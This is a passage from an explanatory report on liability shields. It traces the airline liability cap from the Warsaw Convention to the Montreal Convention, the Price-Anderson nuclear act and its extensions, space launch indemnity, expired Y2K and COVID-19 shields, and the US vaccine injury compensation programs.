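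In 1965, the US administration tried to make the protocol acceptable by combining it with a law requiring American airlines to buy $50,000 of insurance for each passenger. Airlines, insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers all opposed the insurance requirement, and the bill had no chance of passing. The administration then asked the airlines to accept a limit of $100,000 by contract, and they refused. On November 15, 1965, it gave notice that the United States would leave the Warsaw Convention in six months. It offered to stay if other governments seemed likely to agree to a limit of about $100,000 and the airlines accepted $75,000 in the meantime.

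This threat worked after persuasion had failed. Lu (1997) explains in *The Crisis of Unification of Private Air Law* that foreign airlines feared unlimited liability, unpredictable settlements and much higher premiums if the treaty stopped covering the largest share of the world's international traffic. They gave in on May 13, 1966, two days before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Under the Montreal Agreement, airlines accepted a limit of $75,000 per passenger, including legal costs, on journeys to, from or through the United States. They also gave up the defense that they had taken all necessary measures, which made them strictly liable up to that sum.

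The agreement was a contract among airlines, so other governments did not need to ratify it. It also left travelers with very unequal protection. The limit for a death could be $8,300, $16,600 or $75,000, depending on the route and the treaties each country had joined.

### Ways around the cap

American lawyers attacked the cap in court. In *Lisi v. Alitalia-Linee Aeree Italiane*, a federal appeals court held that the treaty required an airline to deliver the ticket in a way that gave the passenger a reasonable chance to buy insurance or decide not to fly. After a TWA flight crashed off Greece in 1974, families who blamed a bomb sued the airline's president and another executive instead of the company. The trial judge allowed the suit, partly on the ground that air travel no longer needed protection as an infant industry. The Second Circuit reversed him because anyone could otherwise avoid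 the cap by suing an employee, whom the airline would then have to reimburse.

The longest fight followed the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after the airliner strayed into Soviet airspace. All 269 people aboard died. The families first argued that the airline had lost the cap because its tickets printed the warning about limited liability in eight-point type instead of the ten-point type required by the 1966 agreement. The US government supported them, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument. In 1989, a jury found wilful misconduct, and an appeals court upheld that finding two years later. The trials to set damages did not begin until the mid-1990s. Rapoport and Ephraimson-Abt, who wrote from the families' side, say the litigation lasted seventeen years.

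Proving wilful misconduct remained difficult. After an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a judge ruled without a trial that the crew's conduct was bad enough to break the cap. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1999, holding that passengers had to show that the crew actually knew its conduct would probably cause harm. The cap still protected airlines, but disputes over it could keep them in court for years.

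### What inflation did to the limit

The treaty's drafters had defined the sum in gold, which might have protected it against inflation. The 125,000 francs represented about 237 ounces of gold, worth $8,300 at the official price of $35 an ounce. But governments kept converting the sum at an official price even as the market price rose far above it. In 1995 the limit was still about $10,000, when it would have been $91,000 at that year's market price of roughly $384 an ounce.

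The table shows what each limit would have been in 1995 if it had kept pace with the US consumer price index. It adjusts the Warsaw limit for inflation from 1934, when the United States joined the Warsaw Convention.

| Limit | Original sum | Sum in 1995 | Sum needed in 1995 to keep up with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Convention (from 1934) | $8,300 | about $10,000 | $94,000 |
| Hague Protocol (1955) | $16,600 | about $20,000 | $94,000 |
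| Montreal Agreement (1966) | $75,000 | $75,000 | $353,000 |

The Warsaw limit had lost nearly nine-tenths of its value to inflation. US prices doubled in the two decades after 1934, so the Hague increase only restored the limit's original value. The United States later obtained a $75,000 limit by threatening to leave the convention, but by 1995 that amount bought less than the original $8,300 limit had in 1934.

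### Two failed treaties

Governments tried twice more to save the cap by raising it. A protocol signed in Guatemala City in 1971 would have set the limit at about $100,000 and made airlines strictly liable up to that sum. In exchange, the limit would have applied even in cases of wilful misconduct. Shipping nations made a similar trade in their 1976 Convention.

The trade failed in aviation. The Guatemala City protocol could take effect only if countries with a large share of the world's air traffic ratified it, and Lu concludes that this gave the United States a veto. A 1975 protocol removed that condition and set the limit at 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund defines using a basket of major currencies. To satisfy Congress, the US government drew up a plan to pay American victims compensation beyond the limit, but the Senate still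 refused to consent to the protocol. Lu attributes the refusal to senators who wanted airlines to face unlimited liability for deaths and injuries. Other countries were unwilling to go ahead without the United States, the largest market.

With the treaties stalled, countries began to act on their own. Italy's constitutional court struck down the limit in 1985, and a 1988 law then required every airline serving Italy to accept a liability limit of 100,000 SDR and carry insurance for it. Britain required its airlines to accept the same limit as a condition of their licenses, and Australia later set its limit at 260,000 SDR.

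### The airlines give up the cap

In November 1992, Japan Airlines, All Nippon Airways and Japan Air System went further and waived the limit altogether. They accepted strict liability for the first 100,000 SDR of a claim and kept the right to contest any amount above that by proving they had taken all necessary measures.

Lu gives several reasons for the waiver. Japanese airlines had faced unlimited liability on domestic flights since 1982, and their insurance costs had not risen as a result. The SDR had also fallen against the yen, so that 100,000 SDR was worth 35.7 million yen in 1975 but only 15 million in 1994. The airlines also hoped that the waiver, together with their safety record, would attract passengers.

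Other airlines now faced different rules in different countries. Their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), asked the US government for an exemption from antitrust law so that its members could negotiate a new limit together. The US Department of Transportation's *Order on Discussion Authority Regarding Limits and Conditions of Passenger Liability* (1995) granted the exemption. The department reasoned that treaties took too long, that airlines acting one by one would leave some passengers without enough protection, and that rules imposed by the US alone could provoke its trading partners.

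An IATA conference in June 1995 recommended a limit of $350,000, almost exactly the 1966 sum adjusted for inflation. The United States made clear it would oppose any limit on its citizens' claims. On October 31, twelve airlines signed an agreement in Kuala Lumpur to waive the cap, and O'Toole reported in *Flight International* that US airlines were understood to have followed a week later. Airlines in developing countries, especially in Africa, worried because an airline with low fares and expensive insurance could now face claims based on American or Japanese incomes. IATA offered to help them buy insurance jointly.

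The larger airlines had less to fear. Lu cites a European Commission estimate that abolishing the limit would add insurance costs of 0.1 to 0.35 percent of an airline's total operating costs. For the world's scheduled airlines in 1995, that would have been roughly $260 million to $910 million, compared with operating profits of $14 billion. The larger airlines also expected to save on litigation. O'Toole quotes IATA's legal expert, Lorne Clark, predicting "far more settlements out of court" over the next ten years. Rapoport and Ephraimson-Abt, who advocated the change, later reported that victims received more money sooner under the new agreements.

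By late 1996, the signatories carried more than 80 percent of scheduled international traffic. The US Transportation Department proposed several conditions for approving the agreements, including that airlines let the law of a passenger's home country determine damages on flights to or from the United States. IATA and foreign airlines objected, and in January 1997 the department approved the agreements without the conditions.

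### The two tiers

The waivers were still contracts, so airlines that had not signed them could rely on the old limits. Governments therefore adopted the Montreal Convention in May 1999 to replace the Warsaw system. The convention took effect in November 2003, shortly after the United States ratified it, according to *The Warsaw System on air carriers liability*, a history by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. Major airlines had little reason left to resist the treaty, since it largely required all airlines to accept what the major ones already had.

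The Montreal Convention divides a claim for death or injury into two tiers. Up to a threshold, originally 100,000 SDR, the airline is strictly liable. Above the threshold, it owes the rest of the proven damages, with no cap, unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The airline can reduce either part if the passenger's carelessness contributed to the injury.

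If a passenger dies and the family proves losses of $2 million, the airline ordinarily owes all of it. If the airline proves that neither it nor its staff was negligent, it owes only up to the threshold, which was about $202,500 at the October 2024 exchange rate. A family that proves losses of $50,000 receives $50,000 in either case. The threshold is therefore not a cap on death and injury claims, although ICAO called it the "limit for death or bodily injury" when it announced the latest increase.

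The treaty also requires ICAO to check the sums against inflation every five years. ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) shows that the threshold rose to 128,821 SDR on December 28, 2019, and to 151,880 SDR on December 28, 2024. Countries did not have to ratify a new treaty for either increase, whereas the Hague Protocol took eight years to come into force.

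The original cap, $8,300 in 1934, would be about $194,000 in 2024 dollars, slightly less than the current threshold. An airline now owes roughly as much when it did nothing wrong as the most a family could normally recover then.

The old cap can still apply to some trips. The Montreal Convention had 140 member states in October 2024, but a one-way trip between two countries can fall under an older treaty unless both have joined. The American Society of International Law's *International Air Transportation* (2014), a guide for judges, notes that the airlines' own agreements may raise or remove the limit in such cases.

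### Why this cap ended and the shipping cap did not

The industry's maturity cannot explain why airlines lost their cap. Wright declared the original reason for the cap obsolete in 1957, but airlines kept it for another forty years. Shipping is a far older industry and still has a cap.

American pressure probably mattered most. US airlines faced unlimited liability on many domestic flights, so under the treaty an American family received less for a death on an international flight than it might have for one on a domestic flight. Because so much traffic passed through the United States, the US government could seriously harm foreign airlines by leaving the treaty. American shipowners, by contrast, also had a cap under domestic law, and Congress has shown little interest in removing it for large ships.

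The airline cap's effect on victims was also easier to see. The law set a single limit on what an airline owed for any passenger's death, and airlines had to warn passengers about it with their tickets. With a shipping fund, nobody knows before an accident how little each victim will get.

Airlines could also end their cap without waiting for governments, because the special-contract clause let them waive it. An airline that did so could hope to win passengers, whereas a shipowner would gain no customers by offering to pay more to the owners of bridges and piers.

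The Montreal Convention offers some support for the idea that the type of victim matters. It removed the cap on claims for deaths and injuries but kept one for cargo, now 26 SDR (about $35) per kilogram. Businesses that ship goods by air can insure them for their full value, and they have not campaigned against the cargo cap the way the families of dead passengers campaigned against theirs.

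## What happens when a shield has an expiry date?

The American shipping cap of 1851 and the airline cap of 1929 had no end date, so anyone who wanted to remove them had to persuade a legislature or a treaty conference to act. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in September 1957 for the new nuclear power industry, had a sunset clause under which new reactors could get its protection only until August 1967. Congress has since extended that deadline to the end of 2065 and changed who would pay for an accident.

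### The bargain of 1957

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but the companies soon found that they could not buy enough insurance. The Price-Anderson Act was originally meant to guarantee money for the victims of a catastrophic accident and to remove the threat of enormous claims that kept companies out of the industry, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021). Their report, *The Price-Anderson Act*, was drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

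The law required the owner of a large reactor to buy all the liability insurance available on the market, which was then $60 million. The government promised to cover another $500 million, and the law capped total liability at the combined $560 million. In an accident that caused $1 billion of harm, insurers would have paid $60 million, taxpayers $500 million, and victims would have lost the other $440 million. The reactor's owner would have paid only its premiums. WASH-740, a government study from March 1957, had estimated that the worst conceivable accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the cap.

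The protection also covered the firms that designed, supplied or serviced the reactor, so a victim could bring a claim to the reactor's owner without working out which company was to blame. In 1966, Congress added something closer to the Warsaw Convention's exchange. After a severe release of radiation, owners would have to give up most of their legal defenses, and claimants would need to prove their loss and its cause but not anyone's fault. This mattered because many states did not yet apply strict liability to nuclear accidents. Proving the cause can still be hard, because a cancer may appear decades after exposure and looks the same as one with a different cause.

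### Every extension

The table follows the list of amendments compiled by Arceneaux and colleagues, with the 2024 extension added.

| Enacted | New end date | What else changed | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | 1967, as before | Reactors with a construction permit by the deadline stayed eligible if their operating license came later | Reactors took years to build |
| September 1965 | August 1977 | Each extra dollar of private insurance replaced a dollar of government indemnity | Utilities still wanted a limit, and insurers planned to offer more |
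| December 1975 | August 1987 | Reactor owners would share losses above the insurance, up to $5 million per reactor | To move the burden from the government to the industry |
| August 1988 | August 2002 | Owners' share rose to $63 million per reactor, adjusted for inflation; federal courts took over the lawsuits | To enlarge the pool for victims while keeping a limit |
| February 2003 | 2004 | Nothing of substance | A stopgap while a larger energy bill was pending |
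| August 2005 | December 2025 | Owners' share rose to $95.8 million; some groups of small reactors counted as one | To keep companies willing to build and supply reactors |
| March 2024 | December 2065 | Owners' share unchanged | To give investors in new designs certainty |

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts only five extensions. That count fits if it excludes the 1964 amendment, which did not move the deadline, and the brief 2003 extension.

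For almost fifty years, industry witnesses gave Congress much the same reason to limit liability. As Arceneaux and colleagues summarize it, power companies and suppliers would probably stay out of the industry without a limit. A General Electric executive made this case in 1957, followed by representatives of the utilities in 1965 and 1985 and of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, in 2005. The witnesses knew their companies' plans better than anyone, but they also had a strong incentive to say this whether or not it was true, and Congress never tested the claim by letting the protection end for good.

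Going by the dates in the table, Congress let the authority to cover new reactors lapse for a year from August 1987, for about six months from August 2002, and again before the 2005 act. The lapses did little damage because a reactor that already has the protection keeps it for as long as it operates, so the sunset clause could threaten only companies that wanted to build. American utilities were ordering no new reactors in any of these periods, so the lapses didn't test whether a company would build without the shield.

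### Reactor owners replace the taxpayer

Congress had expected from the start that the government would eventually stop backing the industry. The 1965 amendments began this process by reducing the indemnity as private insurance grew. In 1975 Congress took a larger step and created "retrospective premiums", which owners of large reactors pay only after an accident. If the damage from an accident at any one of these reactors exceeds that reactor's insurance, all the owners split the excess, up to a maximum for each reactor.

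By November 1982, the country had 80 large reactors. Their owners could owe $5 million per reactor, or $400 million in total, and private insurance had reached $160 million. Together, the two sums came to exactly $560 million, so the government indemnity for large reactors ended.

Victims had gained little from the change so far. Because the cap had stayed at $560 million, each dollar from the industry had replaced a dollar from the government. Inflation had also reduced the cap's value by about 70 percent, from $5 billion in 1957 to $1.5 billion in 1982, both in 2019 dollars. Price-Anderson had the same problem as the Warsaw limit, even though Congress had renewed the act twice.

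The 1988 amendments dealt with this by raising the maximum to $63 million per reactor and tying it to inflation. At $63 million each, the 80 reactors of 1982 alone would have produced more than $5 billion. The amendments also gave victims more time to sue. Under the 1966 rules, an owner could reject a claim as too late if the victim sued more than ten years after a severe accident. Congress extended that to twenty years in 1975 and removed the limit in 1988, so that victims only had to sue within three years of learning of their injury and its cause.

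The 1957 arrangement still applies to power reactors under 100 megawatts. They do not pay into the industry pool, and their liability limit is still $560 million, with the government paying whatever their insurance does not cover. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a NuScale-designed plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, where a single policy of at most $74 million would cover the whole plant. The government also indemnifies the contractors that run the Energy Department's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion, though it can fine them for safety violations.

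### The Supreme Court accepts the cap

In the 1970s, an environmental group, a labor union and people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina challenged the cap in court, arguing that it deprived victims of their property without due process. A federal judge agreed in 1977 and struck it down. He found that the capped amount was not rationally related to the possible losses, that victims received nothing adequate in exchange, and that the law tended to encourage carelessness.

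The Supreme Court unanimously reversed him in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). To bring the case, the neighbors had to show that the law was harming them, so they argued that Duke Power would not have built the plants without it. The Court accepted this argument, which was also the industry's main argument for the shield, and ruled that the neighbors had the right to challenge the law.

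On the merits, Chief Justice Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which courts rarely overturn. He considered $560 million reasonable given how unlikely a larger accident seemed. He also relied on a 1975 amendment in which Congress promised to review any accident that exceeded the cap and take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public. In his view, that promise, a guaranteed fund and payment without proof of fault were together a fair substitute for suing a utility that might go bankrupt. He rejected the concern that the cap would encourage carelessness, arguing that it left safety licensing unchanged and that the utility would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident.

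Two of the three things Burger relied on came from amendments passed after 1957. If Congress had left the original law alone, the cap would have been harder to defend. But the promise is weaker than it may sound, because it does not commit Congress to any sum or source of money.

### What the pool would pay

Less than a year after the ruling, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident led to more claims under the law than any other, but insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Claims from an American reactor accident have never exceeded the private insurance, so the system of shared payments has never been used.

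As of February 2025, each reactor site carried $500 million of insurance. The owners of 95 reactors could also owe up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge if that was not enough. This brought the pool to about $16.3 billion, roughly two and a half times the 1957 cap after inflation, with no government money in it.

To protect the owners' finances, the law limits their payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, or about $2.3 billion a year across all reactors. Collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

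It might also be too little. Arceneaux and colleagues looked at the reactor owners' risk assessments, in which the worst accidents caused between $6 billion and $57 billion of economic harm outside the plant. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have passed $90 billion. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for three simultaneous accidents at one site would be $47.8 billion. Victims would need a special act of Congress to recover the rest.

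The shield protects an individual company more than the size of the pool suggests. A company that owns one reactor would owe about $166 million for an accident there, around 1 percent of the pool, and the owner of a perfectly run reactor a thousand miles away would owe the same. Liability therefore gives an owner only a weak reason to take care, though it would still lose its reactor in an accident. Because each owner also pays for accidents at other plants, the owners do have a reason to watch one another.

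The original complaint about insurance still has some merit. The $60 million that insurers offered in 1957 would be about $680 million in 2025 dollars, which is more than the $500 million available now. Defenders of the law can fairly say that the private market has never grown to match the risk. Critics answer that sparing companies the cost of the worst accidents is an unjustified subsidy, however much insurers can offer.

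### Forty more years

Congress had required the NRC to report by the end of 2021 on whether the law was still needed. The report recommended extending it, but only for ten years. Reactors were closing, and losing twenty would take $3.3 billion out of the pool. Developers were also working on new designs that might need different rules. A ten-year term would have given Congress an early chance to address both.

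The industry objected to the short term. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech* argued that an early deadline would add to the uncertainty investors in new reactors already faced about construction, supply chains and regulation. It also argued that new tax credits had made further closures unlikely. A Senate bill proposed twenty years, while the institute preferred forty to fifty, or no end date. The Department of Energy (2023) also supported continuation, describing the indemnity for its contractors as "without an equivalent and adequate alternative".

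Congress chose forty years and put the extension in a spending bill. The argument that a long extension gives companies certainty has some force, because a reactor can take a decade to plan and build. But a company that gets its license before the deadline is protected for the life of the plant. A ten-year extension would therefore have worried only those who expected to need a license later and doubted that Congress would extend the law again, even though it always had before.

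The longer term takes leverage away from people who want a larger pool, because the industry most needs something from Congress when a deadline is near. The changes of 1965, 1975, 1988 and 2005 all came in laws that also moved the deadline. Congress can still amend the law at any time, as it did in 1966 when it changed victims' rights, but the next deadline is not until 2065.

### Rockets

Congress gave space launch companies a similar arrangement in 1988, also with an end date. Under two treaties, the United States is liable to other countries for damage caused by objects launched from its territory, so the government already bore some of the risk.

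A licensed launch company must insure against the "maximum probable loss" to other people and their property. The Federal Aviation Administration calculates this for each operation as the largest loss one could reasonably expect. The company never has to buy more than $500 million of cover, or more than the world market can supply at a reasonable price. If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion of the excess in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. The company is responsible for anything beyond that, so the law provides an indemnity rather than a liability cap.

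The indemnity is also not guaranteed. Under the statute quoted in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, the government can pay only if Congress provides the money, either in advance or by approving a compensation plan after the accident. It will not pay for harm caused by a company's willful misconduct.

Congress first extended the indemnity in 1992 and has moved the date nine times since then.

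| Enacted | New end date |
|---|---|
| 1999 | December 2000 |
| 2000 | December 2001 |
| 2000, in a second law | December 2004 |
| 2004 | December 2009 |
| 2009 | December 2012 |
| 2013 | December 2013 |
| 2014 | December 2016 |
| 2015 | September 2025 |
| 2024 | September 2028 |

In 2013 and 2014, Congress extended the space launch indemnity only after its expiry date had passed. Resources' *Space Launch Risk Redux* described the indemnity around that time as becoming "a new annual rite of winter". In December 2024, SpaceNews reported that a defense bill included the current version. It covers any launch whose license application is complete by September 30, 2028, so it was still in force in late 2026.

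The stated reasons for the shield have shifted away from the industry's youth. In Satellite News' *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004), an aerospace lobbyist named McCartan acknowledged that better technology had left the industry "in a much better position now than we were in 1988" but predicted that it "would probably wither" without some risk-sharing. Another argument was about foreign rivals. GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2012 that China, France and Russia put no limit on the government's share. English shipowners had made a similar complaint about foreign rivals in 1733.

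The American launch industry is no longer small. American companies carried out 154 launches in 2024, nearly 60 percent of the world's total, according to an analysis cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). SpaceX carried out about five in six of them.

These renewals changed much less than the nuclear ones did. In 1998 Congress extended the indemnity to spacecraft returning to Earth, and in 2015 to claims against paying passengers. But it never built a shared industry fund or reduced the government's layer. GAO found that the FAA had used the same method to calculate required insurance since 1988, without updating important parts of it. If the method sets the figure too low, the taxpayer starts paying too soon. SpaceNews reported that required insurance averaged $99 million per launch around 2012, so an error could matter a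 good deal.

Frequent deadlines do not guarantee that Congress will review the indemnity often. One reason may be that no claim had exceeded a launch company's insurance, at least up to 2012, so the indemnity had cost the government nothing in claims. A one-year extension inside a larger bill also gives Congress little reason to reopen the details.

### Shields that did lapse

The Y2K Act of 1999 protected businesses from some of the lawsuits they feared if computers that stored years as two digits failed in 2000. Plaintiffs had to give notice and allow up to 90 days for a response and a repair before suing. The act also capped punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, and in most cases made each defendant pay only for its own share of the harm. It did not apply to claims for death or personal injury. The act covered failures that occurred before January 1, 2003. After that,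 there was almost nothing left for it to cover, so no company had a reason to ask for an extension.

Many of the state laws that shielded businesses from COVID-19 lawsuits also expired, though some lasted longer than planned. Georgia's 2020 law protected businesses from most claims over infection unless they had been grossly negligent or worse. It was due to stop covering new claims in July 2021, but the legislature extended it by a year while the virus was still spreading, then let it lapse. Florida gave health care providers a second period of protection, which ended in June 2023.

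Other states departed from this pattern. Texas wrote part of its 2021 liability law to apply to future pandemics as well. New York repealed its immunity for hospitals and nursing homes in April 2021, a year after granting it, following an outcry over deaths in nursing homes.

The Y2K and Georgia laws protected companies from a hazard that came from outside their business and then passed or receded. After that, a restaurant or a software firm could carry on much as before without the shield. But the risk of a nuclear or launch accident lasts as long as the industry does, and each new reactor or rocket gives some company a new reason to want protection. Reactor owners and launch companies also have a stronger incentive to ask for an extension, because they are few and a liability rule is worth a great deal to each of them, while the COVID-19 laws spread a modest benefit over almost every business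 in a state.

The end of the hazard cannot be the whole explanation, though, because one shield lapsed while its hazard, terrorism, remained. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress allowed the secretary of transportation to certify that an airline had been the victim of a terrorist act. Under the U.S. Code, the airline then owed people outside the plane no more than $100 million in total, and the government was responsible for the rest. The provision stopped applying to new attacks on December 11, 2014. The government also stopped selling airlines war-risk insurance at that time, after private insurers had returned to the market, and this probably made the cap easier to give up. Nuclear insurers have never offered enough coverage to make a similar change possible.

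### A review clause that ended nothing

European legislators tried a milder method in the Product Liability Directive of 1985. They made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products unless scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. Lawyers call this exception the development-risks defense. It leaves people injured by an undiscoverable danger, such as an unknown side effect, to bear the cost themselves.

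Member states disagreed about the defense, so the directive allowed them to leave it out of their national laws. Finland and Luxembourg left it out entirely, and some other countries left it out only for particular products. After ten years, the European Commission was to report on how the defense had affected consumers and the market, and the Council, which represents the member governments, was to decide whether to repeal the defense.

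The Commission reported in 1995 and 2001 and proposed no repeal either time. The Council could act only on a proposal from the Commission, so the defense continued. In a 2004 study for the Commission, Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, supported keeping the defense, saying it helped balance consumer protection against the incentive to innovate.

The directive's replacement, adopted in October 2024, keeps the defense for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Countries that had excluded the defense may continue to exclude it, and others may exclude it for specific types of product if they can justify the change. The new directive has another review clause, with a first report due by December 2030.

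A sunset clause at least forced the American nuclear industry to go back to Congress, where it accepted larger payments in return for more time. European manufacturers did not need to offer anything, because the defense would stay in place if nobody acted.

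## Why do vaccine makers still have their own injury system?

American vaccine makers also have a liability shield with no end date, but unlike European manufacturers, they had to accept a tax on each dose of a covered vaccine in exchange. Buyers pay the tax, and the money compensates people who may have been injured. Congress created this system in 1986, after insurers refused to cover one vaccine and manufacturers stopped making another.

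### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Four companies agreed to make the vaccine, but their insurers would not cover it. The insurers worried less that the vaccine would be dangerous than that, among so many recipients, some would fall ill by coincidence and sue. Even winning those lawsuits would be expensive.

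The companies would not go ahead without insurance, so in August Congress made the United States the defendant in their place. Vaccination began on October 1 and stopped on December 16, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. About 45 million people had received the shot by then, and the pandemic never came. Researchers later put the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Around 4,000 people filed claims totaling more than $3 billion, and the government eventually paid about $90 million.

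That comes to $2 per person vaccinated, which a manufacturer could easily have added to the price. But nobody knew the figure in the summer of 1976, and insurers could not rule out a bill many times larger.

### Whooping cough in the 1980s

The next crisis involved an old and widely used vaccine, DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). States required it for school. Many parents came to believe, especially after a 1982 television documentary, that the pertussis part had caused permanent brain damage in their children. According to the Supreme Court, plaintiffs filed only nine suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.

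Two of the three American makers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. The price rose from roughly ten cents a dose early in the decade to $11.40 in 1986, about $8 of which went into a reserve for lawsuits. When production problems caused a shortage in 1984, federal officials advised doctors to postpone the later doses so that infants could get the first ones.

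Later research largely failed to confirm that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage. This strengthens the makers' case, because lawsuits had nearly ended the vaccine's supply over an injury it may not have caused. It also meant that a fund paying only well-supported claims would disappoint many of the families who had asked for one.

Those families helped write the law. A group called Dissatisfied Parents Together wanted compensation without a trial but insisted on keeping the right to sue, while manufacturers wanted the lawsuits to stop.

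### How the 1986 Act works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act set up a no-fault compensation fund, which began taking claims in October 1988. *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Congress was responding to fears that lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages. The infant-industry argument doesn't really apply here, because Congress wasn't acting to protect a young industry.

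The money comes from a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax is 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot. Manufacturers pay the tax but can pass it on to buyers, including the federal government, which buys the vaccines for about half of American children.

An injured person files a petition against the secretary of health and human services, usually within three years of the first symptom. The injury must generally have lasted more than six months, required surgery in hospital or caused death. A special master hears the case without a jury. The US Court of Federal Claims has up to eight of these officers, who work much like judges.

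Although the program is no-fault, claimants still have to connect the injury to the vaccine. The easier way is through the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal regulation that lists recognized injuries for each of 16 vaccines and how soon they must appear. For example, if someone develops Guillain-Barré syndrome between 3 and 42 days after a flu shot, the program presumes the shot caused it unless the government proves another cause. Anyone whose injury is not on the table must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, using a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

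A successful claimant can recover medical costs and lost earnings, which have no fixed maximum, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. If the vaccinated person has died, the estate receives $250,000. Congress has never raised either sum or indexed it to inflation. Since $250,000 in 1986 was worth about $735,000 in 2025 dollars, these payments have lost roughly two-thirds of their value, much as the Warsaw Convention's limit did. The fund also pays the claimant's lawyer, even in a losing case if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

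The claimant can then accept the judgment and lose the right to sue the maker over the same injury, or reject it, give up the award, and sue in an ordinary court. A claimant can also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. The Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that a decision takes two to three years on average, which means many claimants could use this option.

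A lawsuit at that stage is harder to win than before 1986. The Act presumes that a maker's warnings were adequate if they met federal requirements, and it generally rules out punitive damages for a maker that followed the rules. If the maker prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings, the Act also bars claims over "unavoidable" side effects. Lawyers argued for more than two decades over what "unavoidable" meant.

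### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

Hannah Bruesewitz received Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992, at five months old. She began having seizures within a day and was left with a seizure disorder and developmental delays. Her parents filed a petition in April 1995. One month earlier, the government had removed her type of seizure disorder from the table of injuries presumed to be caused by the vaccine, so they had to prove that the vaccine had caused it. The special master ruled against them. They rejected the judgment and sued, arguing that Lederle should have been selling a safer design.

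Courts recognize three main kinds of product defect: a bad batch, a failure to warn of a danger, and a bad design. The Bruesewitzes' claim depended on the third. Since 1981, Japan had been using an acellular pertussis vaccine, which contained only parts of the bacterium and caused fewer reactions.

In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled six to two for Wyeth, which by then owned Lederle. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the Act protects a maker only if the vaccine was properly prepared and came with proper warnings, but does not mention design. He argued that if a maker could be liable for failing to use another design, no side effect would count as unavoidable, because some other design could always have avoided it. He considered the protection part of a bargain in which the tax on vaccines paid for compensation.

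Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, argued that the word "unavoidable" required each maker seeking protection to show that no safer design would have worked as well at an acceptable cost. She warned that without that requirement, nobody would make companies keep their designs up to date, because federal regulators approve vaccines without requiring them to be as safe as possible.

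The acellular vaccine replaced the old one in the United States during the 1990s, after regulators approved it for infants. This does not show who was right about incentives, because it happened before the ruling, when makers could not be sure that design claims were barred. The newer vaccine causes fewer reactions, but its protection wears off sooner, and trade-offs like this make design claims difficult for a jury.

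The ruling still allowed claims over bad batches and inadequate warnings, but warning claims are also hard to win. In March 2025, a federal judge in North Carolina ruled for Merck in about 200 suits over warnings for its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, holding that federal drug law preempted the claims.

### The emergency shield

People injured by COVID-19 vaccines cannot use the 1986 program. A separate law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act), covers them. Congress passed it in December 2005, when officials feared a bird flu pandemic. If the health secretary declares a threat, companies that make or distribute drugs, vaccines and equipment against it, and the people who administer them, are immune from nearly all injury claims. The exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence in a federal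 court in Washington.

Each declaration has an end date, but the secretary can extend it without a vote in Congress. GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation* lists declarations for anthrax and pandemic flu that took effect in 2008 and run through 2027. The COVID-19 declaration lasts until the end of 2029, although the federal public health emergency ended in May 2023.

Instead of suing, injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, also run by HRSA. They have one year to do so, and the evidence must be "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific", according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The program covers medical costs and lost income only if nobody else has paid them. It does not pay for pain and suffering or lawyers' fees, and applicants cannot appeal to a court.

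| | 1986 program, to August 1, 2026 | Countermeasures program, to June 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Found eligible for payment | 13,310 (50 percent of decisions) | 149 (2 percent of decisions) |
| Paid so far | 13,283 | 90 |
| Dismissed or denied | 13,360 | 7,855 |
| Pending | About 3,400 | 6,756 |

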